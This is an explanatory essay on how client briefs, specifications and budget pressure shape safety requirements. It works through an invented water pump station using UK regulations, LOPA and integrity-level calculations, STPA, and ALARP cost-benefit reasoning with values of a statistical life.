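# How client specifications and budget pressure shape safety requirements in engineered systems

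## Who decides how safe a system must be

A safety requirement is a testable statement of what an engineered system must do, or must never do, so that it does not harm people. For example, a lift must not move while its doors are open, and a boiler must shut off its burner before the pressure gets too high. Engineers can calculate much of what goes into these requirements, such as the pressure at which a steel shell will split, but they cannot calculate what chance of splitting is acceptable or how much money to spend on reducing it. Someone has to decide that, and often it is neither the person who does the calculation nor the person exposed to the danger.

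The US military explicitly leaves the decision to the responsible official. The Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012) defines acceptable risk as risk that this official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". The standard also includes time and cost in its definition of system safety, which aims for acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost" (quoted by Fairley, Pyster and Squires in *System Safety*, an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering).

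### The parties

This section uses an invented example throughout, in which a water company wants a station to pump water to a tank on a hill, 60 metres up. A surge vessel stands next to the pumps. It is a closed steel tank of water and compressed air that cushions the pressure swings when a pump stops suddenly. A public footpath runs along the fence. Six parties have a stake in the station.

| Party | Knows best | Pays for | Answers for |
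|---|---|---|---|
| Client (the water company) | Why it wants the station, what it already owns, how much money there is | The project | Allowing enough time and money; passing on what it knows |
| Designer (a consulting engineer) | How the parts behave together and how they can fail | Its own hours, out of a fixed fee | Removing or reducing foreseeable risks; telling others about the rest |
| Contractor (a builder) | What its crew really installed | Labour and materials, out of the price it bid | Building safely and to the design |
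| Operator (the company's operations staff) | How the station behaves day to day | Power, upkeep and repairs | Staying within safe limits; having the vessel examined |
| Regulator | The law, and failures at other sites | Inspection | Enforcing the law |
| People exposed (maintenance crews, walkers) | Crews: the faults they see. Walkers: almost nothing | Nothing in money; they bear the injuries | Crews: reporting dangers. Walkers: nothing |

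British construction law would cover the station, and its duties start with the client. *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains why: the client controls the contracts, picks the designers and contractors, and determines how much money and time they get. *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* therefore require the client to allocate "sufficient time and other resources". HSE does not expect the client to be an expert or to manage the work itself. That is sensible for a school or a shop that builds once in twenty years, but it means the client, who has the most power over the budget, may know the least about how that budget affects safety.

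A designer must not start work until satisfied that the client knows its duties. The designer must then eliminate foreseeable risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a UK legal test that requires people to keep reducing risk until the burden of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Anyone who selects a product for the building counts as a designer, so a clerk at the contractor's office who substitutes a cheaper valve has a designer's duty for that decision.

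Defence purchasing divides the decision more sharply between client and contractor. Under *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online ASEMS manual for teams that buy equipment, the ministry decides how much risk to tolerate in return for a military capability, and contractors decide how to meet that level. But the ministry can hardly pick a level without knowing what each one costs, and it usually depends on the contractor for that information.

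The regulator sees less than the public might suppose, because it depends on others to report large construction projects and dangerous pressure vessels. HSE must be notified of a construction project that will exceed 500 person-days, or that will last more than 30 working days with over 20 people on site at once. Twelve people working for ten weeks come to 600 person-days, so the water company must notify HSE. It would not have to with a crew of eight, although every other duty would still apply. Once the station is running, *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* require an outside examiner who finds that the vessel poses imminent danger to report it to the authority within 14 days.

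Among the people exposed, workers have a legal right to be consulted by the contractor in charge of the site. The same rules protect walkers on the footpath but give them no comparable right.

### The brief and the hazards

A project begins with a client's brief, which according to HSE normally sets out what the finished structure is for, how the client expects the team to manage health and safety, and a realistic timeframe and budget. The brief can be quite informal. *Industry guidance for clients* (2015), from the construction industry's training board (CITB), allows a brief to consist of conversations.

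Suppose the water company's brief specifies 50 litres a second, in service by 1 June, for £1.5 million. To save money, the company will reuse a surge vessel from a station it closed. The vessel is marked with a maximum pressure of 10 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level). By choosing the vessel to save money, the company has set the project's most important safety figure, its pressure limit, before anyone has analysed the hazards.

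The client's specification may also set the pressure limit wrongly. Suppose the last examiner found corrosion and lowered the vessel's limit to 8 bar, and the report is in a cabinet in the operations office. The pressure regulations require the examiner's report to specify such a change, and they require the operator to keep earlier reports that help to judge whether the system is safe. The construction regulations require the client to give designers the relevant information that it holds or could reasonably obtain. If nobody passes the report on, the designer will read 10 bar off the vessel's plate, and every later document will repeat that figure.

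The next step is the hazard analysis. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, here a vessel under more pressure than its shell can bear. The compressed air makes this hazard serious because air stores far more energy than water at the same pressure and releases it violently. The pressure regulations apply to the vessel only because it contains air; a tank of only cold water at the same pressure would fall outside their definition.

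Hazards tend to be combinations of conditions that are harmless on their own. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* (Firesmith, 2006), a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, gives the example of a lift, which normally moves and normally opens its door, but is hazardous when it moves with the door open. At the pump station, a running pump is normal, and so is a closed outlet valve during maintenance, but together they raise the pressure. A compressor that tops up the air cushion and fails to switch off also raises it.

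*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The footpath raises the risk without changing the hazard, because a burst might now hit people walking there. An analyst whose site plan omits the footpath will identify the hazard correctly but underestimate the risk.

The client can also create a hazard without mentioning safety. A pump that delivers 50 litres a second at a working pressure of 7 bar might reach 9 bar against a closed valve, which a sound 10-bar vessel can take. If the client then asks for spare capacity to serve houses it expects in ten years' time, the designer picks a bigger pump, which reaches 12 bar against the same valve. That one change to the capacity requirement makes a burst possible, so the station needs protection that it did not need before. Firesmith calls such requirements "safety-significant" because they describe the system's ordinary job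 but safety depends on them. This is a good reason for the ASEMS advice to carry out a first safety analysis before inviting bids, while the client can still change its mind at little cost.

### The specification

The *specification* is the document that sets out what designers must build and the conditions under which it must work. It contains functional requirements and safety requirements, which are easy to confuse. A functional requirement, such as "Pump 50 litres a second", describes the service the client is paying for. A safety requirement, such as "The pressure in the vessel must never exceed 10 bar", rules out a state of the system, whatever service it is giving at the time. The two can conflict. For example, a station that never pumps will not burst its vessel, but it fails its functional requirement.

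Firesmith classes a sentence such as "the system shall be safe" as a goal rather than a requirement, because no tester could verify it without knowing how safe the system must be and in what way. His example of a proper requirement is that a subway train, under normal operating conditions, may not move with a door open more often than once in 10,000 trips on average. This includes a condition, a criterion and a threshold. By that standard, even "never exceed 10 bar" is incomplete. The designer still has to specify where to measure the pressure, whether the limit holds during a power failure, and how rarely the protection may fail, which requires a separate calculation.

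The designer also needs a *safe state*, a condition in which the system cannot cause the harm in question. For a burst through overpressure, that means pumps and compressor off. The vessel is not empty then. The water standing in the pipe up to the hilltop tank still presses on it with about 6 bar, which is harmless to a sound shell and quite enough to injure a fitter who opens a hatch. The fitter's safe state is a different one, with the vessel shut off from the pipe and the pressure let out. (Some systems cannot safely stop at all; fail-safe design has other forms for those.)

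The designer puts layers of protection between normal running and the limit. HSE's *Control systems*, a guidance document for major-hazard plants, separates the ordinary controls, which hold a plant within its normal operating limits, from protective trips, which act when it moves towards its safe operating limits. At the pump station, the controls might hold 7 bar, a trip might stop the pumps and compressor at 8.5, and a relief valve might open at 9.5. The client cannot simply omit these devices to save money, because anyone who supplies a pressure system must by law fit the protective devices "necessary for preventing danger". But what counts as necessary is a matter of judgement, which a tight budget can influence. For example, the trip could have its own pressure sensor or share the one the controls use. Sharing is cheaper, but if that sensor sticks at 7 bar, neither the controls nor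 the trip will respond to rising pressure, leaving only the relief valve. For this reason, HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the controls.

Sometimes a component cannot meet its requirement, for example because the relief valve in the budget is too small for the bigger pump. ASEMS lists three options: a manager of suitable rank accepts the risk, the designer changes the design, or the team shifts part of the requirement to something else, such as a procedure. A procedure is tempting because a written instruction ("check that the outlet valve is open before starting the pump") costs almost nothing, but it adds little protection. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, and that exceptional care in design and training might reduce this to one in a hundred.

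There is some evidence that failures most often originate in the specification. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) sorted 34 incidents involving control systems by primary cause. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification accounted for 44 percent, changes after commissioning for 20, design and implementation for 15, operation and maintenance for 15, and installation and commissioning for 6. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The order is still believable, because builders and testers work from the specification and will reproduce its mistakes.

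### Test and handover

The contractor tests the functional requirement by running the pumps and reading a flow meter. Testing the safety requirement means simulating the dangerous state, for instance by closing the outlet valve and checking whether the trip acts at 8.5 bar. If the project is three weeks late, the safety test is easier to put off. Too little water draws complaints on the first morning, but a failed trip can go unnoticed until the valve is shut, because the station still delivers water normally. This is why HSE puts so much weight on repeated testing of protections that cannot detect their own faults.

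Allowing more time for testing won't reveal that a specification sets the wrong safety limit. If nobody consults the examiner's report that limits a vessel to 8 bar, and the specification says 10, the station will pass every test even though the vessel will be unsafe above 8 bar.

At handover, the operator takes over the duties. It may not run the vessel until it has established the safe operating limits and has a written scheme for periodic examination by a competent person. Where more than one contractor has worked on the project, the client must also ensure that the principal designer, who coordinates safety before construction starts, prepares a health and safety file for whoever works on the structure later. The file is the last good chance to record why each figure was chosen. If it gives the trip setting as 8.5 bar without explaining why, a manager who is tired of nuisance stops may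 well raise it to 9.5 bar five years later, and the trip and the relief valve will then act at the same pressure.

### One organisation in several roles

The table above shows six parties, but they are seldom six separate organisations. The water company is both client and operator, as utilities commonly are. Because it will pay for the repairs, it has a reason to buy a decent valve. That incentive is weaker if the construction department answers for the budget and the operations department for the breakdowns. NASA was the client for the Space Shuttle's boosters and also flew the Shuttle, so it both wrote the requirements and had a launch schedule to keep.

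Under the construction regulations, one organisation may hold several roles if it has the skills for each, and a commercial client that fails to appoint a principal designer must do that job itself. HSE's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)* explains that a supplier can agree in writing to take over the examination scheme, operation, maintenance and record keeping of an installed pressure system. The pressure regulations also allow an operator to act as its own examiner. The Ministry of Defence describes itself in the ASEMS guidance as "a self-regulating organisation".

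When the client, designer and operator are not separate organizations, fewer decisions have to be justified to an outside party. A designer who wants another month of testing normally has to persuade a client, and their correspondence at least leaves a record. A company that develops an AI model for general sale may fill all three roles and may set its own release date. Colleagues then argue over the extra month among themselves, under managers who are responsible for both the testing and the release date.

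## From hazard to written requirement

The pump station in the invented example needs a trip that stops the pumps and the compressor when the pressure in the surge vessel reaches 8.5 bar. No trip works every time, so the designer has to know how often this one can be allowed to fail. A cheap trip that fails one time in twenty might do, or the station might need one that fails one time in five thousand. Engineers have a standard method for working this out that takes nothing harder than multiplication and division, but many of the figures come from the client.

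### Finding hazards and choosing a target

In the process industries, such as oil and chemicals, a team usually looks for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). People who know the plant go through its drawings section by section and ask what could cause more flow than intended, less flow, or none, then ask the same about pressure and temperature. At the pump station, asking what could cause more pressure would lead them to the closed outlet valve and the faulty compressor.

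The team then takes the serious hazards to a second study, layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which quantifies them. *Practical experience of combining HAZOP and LOPA studies* describes this sequence on a series of offshore platforms and their connected onshore plants. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a task group suggested LOPA for fuel storage sites too. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, the group wanted a more consistent way to decide how reliable protective systems had to be.

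LOPA estimates how often an accident would happen given the existing protections, and compares that with how often the organisation is prepared to let it happen. The organisation chooses the second figure, and its choice is influenced by the cost of further protection. Suppose the water company settles on one burst vessel in 500,000 years, or 0.000002 a year. That is too rare to check by watching a pump station, so the analyst has to estimate the frequency of bursts from events that are common enough to count.

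### The calculation

Suppose the pressure climbs out of control 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Without the trip, the station has two protections. An alarm sounds at 8 bar, and the operator who should respond to it fails to do so 1 time in 10. A relief valve should open at 9.5 bar, and it sticks 1 time in 100. The vessel bursts only if both fail:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year

That is one burst in 10,000 years, which is fifty times too many. The trip has to make up the difference:

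0.000002 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.02

So the trip may fail on at most 2 percent of the occasions when the station needs it. Engineers call this figure the *probability of failure on demand*. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four bands, the *safety integrity levels*. Level 1 runs from 10 percent down to 1 percent, level 2 from there to 0.1 percent, level 3 to 0.01 percent and level 4 to 0.001 percent. The pump station's trip therefore needs level 1. A higher level costs more because the standard attaches conditions to it, for example on how many faults the hardware must tolerate and how developers must write the software. (These bands apply to protections that a plant needs no more than once a year. For anything busier, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour.)

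The inputs are more optimistic than they look. HSE does not let an analyst claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or 0.088 times a year. A client who says that overpressure arises 0.1 times a year has therefore assumed controls about as good as the rules allow, and almost no other cause of overpressure. The operator's 1 in 10 is also the best figure an analyst can claim before HSE treats the alarm and the person answering it as a safety system, which must then meet level 1 or 2. The multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently, which they won't if, say, the alarm and the trip share a sensor.

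The reliability required of the trip also depends on how the analyst groups the causes. Chambers, in a paper for a chemical engineers' conference on hazards, compares LOPA studies that take one initiating event at a time with studies that take several together. Suppose the pump station's 0.1 a year comes from five causes, each arising 0.02 times a year. An analyst who tests each cause separately against the full target will conclude that the trip is allowed to fail 10 percent of the time. Adding the frequencies first gives the correct answer of 2 percent, because any of the causes can burst the vessel.

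### What happens when the client's figures are wrong

A new station has no operating history, so its designer will ask the water company how often pressure has risen out of control at its other stations and who will be watching the alarm. The table shows what the trip must achieve if the answers are wrong. The relief valve still fails 1 time in 100 in every row.

| Actual conditions at the station | Overpressure events a year | Operator misses the alarm | Bursts a year without the trip | Trip may fail on at most | Level |
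|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the client described | 0.1 | 1 time in 10 | 0.0001 | 2% | 1 |
| Overpressure is ten times as common | 1 | 1 time in 10 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Nobody watches the alarm | 0.1 | Always | 0.001 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Both | 1 | Always | 0.01 | 0.02% | 3 |

Either mistake raises the requirement by one level, and both together raise it by two. If both mistakes are real and the designer has already built a trip that fails 2 percent of the time, the station will have 0.0002 bursts a year, or one every 5,000 years. That is a hundred times the rate the company thought it had agreed to.

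The requirement on the trip becomes stricter if the relief valve is too small for the pump, which could happen if the client asked for spare capacity late in the project. The trip alone would then have to prevent a burst once a year, and it must fail no more than 0.0002 percent of the time, a stricter limit than even level 4 sets. The team would have to change the design itself, for instance by choosing a pump that cannot reach 10 bar.

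This can happen even when the client is honest. The client may have counted only reported overpressure events. It may have had an operator on duty every night when the analyst asked, then cut the night shift two years later to save money. That cut moves the station from the first row of the table to the third, even though the trip itself hasn't changed.

The figures for human error are the least reliable. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) lists several sources an analyst might use, from the site's own records to published data with nothing to support it. It also notes that IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, mentions human factors but gives little or no guidance on including them in a LOPA.

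The client's figures also determine the maintenance bill. A trip that fails unnoticed stays broken until the next test. Suppose the trip fails this way once in 25 years on average (0.04 times a year) and technicians test it annually. Each failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 of the time, which just meets the 2 percent limit. To reach 0.2 percent with the same equipment, the technicians would have to test it about every five weeks. HSE's rule of thumb, which is to test at about a tenth of the expected time between demands, gives the same intervals. A client that reports one overpressure event in ten years, when it really has one a year, would therefore test the trip once a year instead of about ten times.

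If the analyst picks a cautious figure at every step, the safety margins multiply, and the analyst can end up requiring an expensive safety trip that removes very little risk. A client may therefore be right to dispute a pessimistic figure, but it should support its objection with records and be just as ready to correct a figure that is too optimistic.

### Writing it down and checking it

The pump station's requirement might read: "When the pressure in the surge vessel reaches 8.5 bar, the trip must stop the pumps and the compressor within two seconds, and they must stay stopped until an operator resets the trip by hand. The trip may fail on no more than 2 percent of demands, assuming at most one demand in ten years, an operator who answers the alarm nine times in ten, and a full test every year." These assumptions are easy to leave out, but without them a manager who cuts the night shift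 has no way of knowing that the 2 percent limit depended on an operator being there to answer the alarm.

IEC 61511 sets out what a safety requirements specification must contain but not who must write it. In *What was Said, What was not Said*, Jahanian (2025), a safety engineer at an Australian contractor, proposes writing it in stages. The plant's owner starts, because the first version needs the safe states, demand rates and integrity levels. The supplier takes over as the work becomes more technical, and each party checks what the other has written. This is sensible, although it lets the owner set the initial figures that determine how much the trip will cost. The supplier's check of those figures is worth little unless the supplier can see the records behind them.

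Jahanian also defends requirements that no test can verify, such as one to reduce shared causes of failure as far as practically possible. Firesmith would presumably call that a goal. Jahanian argues that an experienced assessor can still read the design and judge whether the team has done enough. That seems right, but a client in a hurry can argue with such a judgement more easily than with a number.

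HSE inspects sites that handle large quantities of dangerous substances. Its *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for evidence, such as hazard studies, the safety requirements specification and test reports, that the company has assigned each safety function to a suitable layer of protection. It also calls for a detailed inspection wherever an instrumented system is the only thing that reduces a risk.

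These documents can show that the trip meets its specification, but not that overpressure arises once in ten years. Operators can begin to check that rate against the station's log. If the rate were correct, the chance of two or more events in the first two years would be less than 2 percent, so an operator that sees two in that time should suspect the rate is wrong and redo the calculation.

### How often the specification is to blame

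HSE's study attributed only 15 of its 34 incidents, or 44 percent, to inadequate specification. Even if the 34 were a random sample of all such incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent.

The 34 incidents were not a random sample. According to FMLink, the booklet describes 12 in detail and summarises the other 22. HSE says it uses case studies to show that "obvious defects could have been prevented". Cases that suit this purpose have a clear lesson, and a missing line in a specification provides a very clear one. HSE maintains that the findings still apply despite the study's age.

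Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, argue more generally that investigators blame requirements too readily. After an accident, investigators can always describe a requirement that would have prevented it, so they can easily conclude that its absence was the cause. Johnson and Holloway compare two studies of software bugs. One covered more than 1,000 bug reports and traced 24 percent to requirements, while the other covered more than 16,000 and traced only 8 percent. They attribute the difference to how the studies classified bugs. The first study had nine main categories and the second had several dozen, so a bug that might have counted as a requirements problem in the first could fall into a more specific category in the second.

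Their main example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine shortly after take-off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The engine's electronic controller had two channels so that one could take over if the other failed, but both had failed. In one channel, some unused memory had changed from ones to zeros and failed an automatic check. This looks like a requirements error, because the developers had misjudged which kind of memory fault to expect, and the manufacturer later changed the software. But the other channel had cracked solder joints, and both channels used the same type of resistor pack, which heating and cooling put under strain. Less than three weeks later, the same aircraft lost power in its left engine, and that controller also had cracked joints in both channels. An investigator who looked only at the software would have missed the solder defect, which was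 still present.

One incident cannot show how often investigators make this mistake, and Johnson and Holloway do not deny that requirements were part of the problem. But the example does show that the category is loosely defined, since whether using the same resistor pack twice is a design fault or a specification fault depends on whether the specification called for different parts. The 44 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how large a share of accidents begins in the specification. The calculation for the trip does not depend on that share, and a demand rate that is ten times too low will still produce a trip that is ten times too weak.

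### Hazards with nothing broken

LOPA counts failures, such as a valve that sticks or an operator who misses an alarm. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that a growing share of accidents involve no such failure. Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew the legs did this. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have helped, because both worked.

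Leveson's method for finding such hazards is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Thomas (2020) describes its four steps in *STPA Introduction*. The analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. Next they look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and finally they work out how each one could occur.

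The third step is the most distinctive. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous: the controller does not give it when safety requires it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, failing to give the command "stop the pumps" is dangerous when the outlet valve is closed, and a HAZOP would have found that. The list also requires analysts to consider when stopping the pumps would be unsafe, even though stopping is supposed to be the safe state.

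Suppose a fitter has shut the surge vessel off from the pipe to inspect it, and the station goes on pumping. The tank on the hill fills up, a switch reports that it is full, and the controller stops the pumps at once, as specified. With no air cushion to absorb the pressure swing, the pipe splits next to the footpath. The switch, the controller, the pumps and the fitter's valve all worked correctly. The table of trip requirements does not cover this accident, because the table starts from overpressure in the vessel. STPA turns the accident into a new safety requirement that the pumps must not run while the vessel is shut off from the pipe.

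The fourth step shows why the controller would give such a command. The controller acts on a *process model*, a set of data representing the plant's condition, which does not include the position of the fitter's valve. *Control*, a chapter in *What Went Wrong?*, describes a similar case from a real plant, where a low-pressure alarm was supposed to warn of a loss of firefighting water. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The designers had wanted to know whether water was available, but had specified an instrument that measured pressure.

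Leveson also includes budgets in the analysis. In her example of a corroding pressure tank, the plant plans to lower the working pressure as the tank ages, but financial pressure may keep it from doing so. A study limited to component failures will include the corrosion but not why nobody lowered the pressure.

The client also helps decide what the analysis covers, because the first step is to identify which losses matter. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* includes a chemical reactor exercise that lists economic loss alongside deaths from toxic exposure, and "unable to produce chemical X" as a hazard alongside a toxic release. This is useful to a client that wants one study to cover both safety and output, but someone has to keep the two apart when they conflict.

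STPA does not estimate how often anything will happen. It can show that the pumps need an interlock to keep them from running without the vessel, but not whether the interlock should meet level 1 or level 3, so it gives a client little help in deciding how much to spend. A project can reasonably use STPA to find hazards and LOPA to work out how reliable the protections must be. Leveson reports that STPA is more effective and cheaper to use than older techniques, but she developed it and bases her claim on her own group's experience.

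### What nobody thought to write

Jahanian thinks engineers neglect what he calls "negative" requirements, which rule something out, like "The pumps must not run while the vessel is shut off." He finds that specifications in the process industry seldom include them. The specifications nearly always describe what a system must do, for example that a valve must close if the pressure in a tank exceeds 98 bar. One of his examples of a negative requirement is that nothing may send a reset command to the trip relay while a pump is in emergency shutdown.

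A negative requirement covers behavior that the positive ones leave out. A trip could meet its requirement by stopping the pumps at 8.5 bar every time, but a fault in its program could still restart them a minute later while the outlet valve is closed. If the specification does not mention restarting, the testers have no reason to wait the extra minute.

Jahanian's explanation is that clients and engineers expect the supplier to know from experience how its equipment can go wrong. That experience covers faults in standard components, which the supplier has seen before, but not faults in the program it writes for one particular plant, where Jahanian thinks the most important errors arise.

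Prohibitions can conflict, so writing more of them is not a complete answer. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay closed unless the train is stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere if passengers have to escape. Someone has to notice the conflict and decide which rule takes priority, preferably before the train enters service.

A team also cannot list everything that must not happen, so Jahanian recommends examining the finished program itself, whatever the specification says. One technique traces how a wrong input or setting could move through the program and cause a dangerous output. Another automatically generates large numbers of test cases and records what the system does in each. He reports that both have found failures that the specification did not cover, although he gives no figures. Both usually need custom-built tools, since few are available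 to buy. A contractor that has bid a fixed price to meet the written requirements has little reason to pay for tools that look for unwritten ones, unless the client has requested and budgeted for that work.

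## How the cost of safety is weighed

The water company in the invented example chose a target of one burst vessel in 500,000 years partly because of the price of further protection. British law limits how much price may influence that choice. The company must reduce the risk so far as is *reasonably practicable*, a phrase the courts still interpret using a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may refuse a precaution only if it can show "a gross disproportion" between the two.

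HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's new staff, contrasts this test with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. (Risk specialists call the test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".) In an ordinary analysis, an organisation adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under the British test, it may have to adopt a measure that costs more than the benefits are worth. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Both can be judged without a calculation, but the trip at the pump station is less obvious.

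### Pricing the trip

Without a trip, the station would have one burst in 10,000 years. A cheap trip that fails one time in ten would reduce that to one in 100,000. Suppose that the station will run for 30 years and that a burst would kill ten people, which is pessimistic for a footpath but keeps the arithmetic simple. The cheap trip then averts:

10 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 30 = 0.027 deaths

In other words, if a thousand such stations each fitted the trip, about 27 fewer people would die over the 30 years.

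To compare this with a price, the analyst needs a *value of a statistical life*, the sum that cost-benefit analysis uses for preventing one expected death. It is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to cut their own chance of being killed by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the cheap trip is worth 0.027 × £2 million, or £54,000. Under an ordinary analysis, the company would buy it at £50,000 and refuse it at £60,000. If costs become grossly disproportionate only at ten times the benefit, the company has to buy it at any price up to £540,000.

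The trip in the company's specification fails 2 percent of the time. Choosing it over the cheap one prevents another 0.0024 deaths, a much smaller benefit. That benefit is worth £4,800, and ten times that benefit is £48,000. Each further improvement has less risk left to remove, so at some point the company may lawfully stop.

These results depend on the client's figures for the hazard. If overpressure is ten times as common as the client reports, both trips are worth ten times as much, and the calculation may wrongly show that the better one is a waste of money. By the same calculation, putting off the cheaper trip for a year appears to lose only £1,800 of benefit.

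### How much is gross?

No court has settled how many times a safety measure's benefit a company must be prepared to spend on it. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), traces the usual rule of thumb to HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry in 1987. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and up to 10 for high risks to the public. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from UKOPA, the association of British pipeline operators, recommends a factor of 10 unless a company already has its own figure.

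Transport for London typically uses a factor of 3. ScotRail also used 3 when deciding how to respond to the investigators' recommendations after the Carmont derailment. That looks low, because ORR supports a larger factor where one event could kill many people, and gives a derailment as an example. The choice of factor can easily decide whether a company has to buy a safety measure. If the cheap trip cost £300,000, the water company could refuse it at a factor of 3 but would have to buy it at a factor of 10.

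Most safety decisions don't involve a numerical cost-benefit analysis. Where an industry has an established good practice, HSE expects companies to follow it or do something at least as effective. Only around half of the companies ORR spoke to could give an example of a numerical analysis, and some said they lacked the skills to do one. The analysis matters most when a project is new or expensive. Greater Anglia, a train operator, planned to spend about £20 million on longer platforms and other changes for its new trains. When the forecast rose well above that, it turned to software that opens only the doors alongside a platform. The software cost far less, which shows why a company should compare several measures before concluding that safety is too expensive.

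Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, now has to use a cost-benefit tool when it responds to recommendations from accident investigators. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a follow-up letter from ORR, describes the tool's first three uses. After a derailment and a collision with a fallen tree, Network Rail accepted recommendations on managing trackside vegetation. After a collision between trains at Salisbury, it declined to change the equipment that stops trains from passing red signals. It concluded that the changes were not reasonably practicable and would not address the poor grip between wheel and rail that the investigation had identified. The letter gives no costs or factors for these decisions, so an outsider cannot tell how close they were.

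### What goes into the sum

A company that wants to avoid a safety measure has an incentive to overstate its cost. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* therefore restricts which costs the company may count. The company may include installation, training and maintenance, as well as production lost during a shutdown required for the work. Oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform doesn't count as lost, because the company can still sell it later. If the decision depends on lost production, the company should show that doing the work during a planned shutdown would not change the result. It must also subtract any savings from the measure, and it cannot use the cost of a luxury version when a plain one would be adequate.

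HSE tells companies to discount future costs by at least 3.5 percent a year but future health and safety benefits by no more than 1.5 percent. At those rates, £1,000 of maintenance in 30 years' time counts as about £360 today, while £1,000 of safety benefit counts as about £640. Discounting would reduce the benefit of the cheap trip from £54,000 to about £43,000, but it would reduce any maintenance costs at a faster rate.

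The checklist also includes an example that shows how small the calculated benefit of preventing a rare disaster can be. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Using values from 2003, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating the explosion over the plant's 25-year life at £9,283. Even if the company were required to spend up to 10 times that benefit, it would not have to spend more than about £93,000.

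That answer depends on the estimated 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion being right. HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Before a company rejects a measure, it should either use cautious figures or show that the cost exceeds the limit by a wide margin. Suppose a safeguard for the chemical plant costs £200,000, roughly twice the limit. If explosions could be three times as likely as the analyst thinks, the limit could be about £300,000, so the company has not shown that it may reject the safeguard.

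Under the checklist, a company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to avoid a specific legal duty, such as the one to fit protective devices to a pressure system, or to justify an intolerable risk. HSE's upper limits for a tolerable risk of death, which UKOPA reproduces, are 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. A company also cannot reject a precaution on the grounds that many machines would need it. ORR tells its inspectors to judge gross disproportion for each activity or piece of equipment, not for the total cost.

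### British and American values

British organisations use similar values for a life. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 for the loss of life itself and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output. The railways used £2,467,000 in 2024, a figure the industry's safety body has since revised, according to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*. UKOPA takes HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million, adjusts it for inflation to about £2.5 million and treats the result as a minimum.

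The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, using the method in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). At $1.30 to the pound, that is more than four times any of the British values.

American regulators also use the value of life differently. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, the department needs an economic analysis for every rule it proposes or adopts. It weighs the costs and benefits for the whole country when it writes the rule, and companies then have to comply. In Britain, the owner of a particular plant often has to weigh them. A plain American comparison has no disproportion factor, but the higher American value of life partly makes up for that. The table shows the most that each approach would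 require the water company to spend.

| Approach | Cheap trip instead of none | Better trip instead of the cheap one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison, £2 million a life | £54,000 | £4,800 |
| Factor of 3, £2 million a life | £162,000 | £14,400 |
| Factor of 10, £2 million a life | £540,000 | £48,000 |
| Plain comparison, $14.2 million a life | $383,000 (about £295,000) | $34,000 (about £26,000) |

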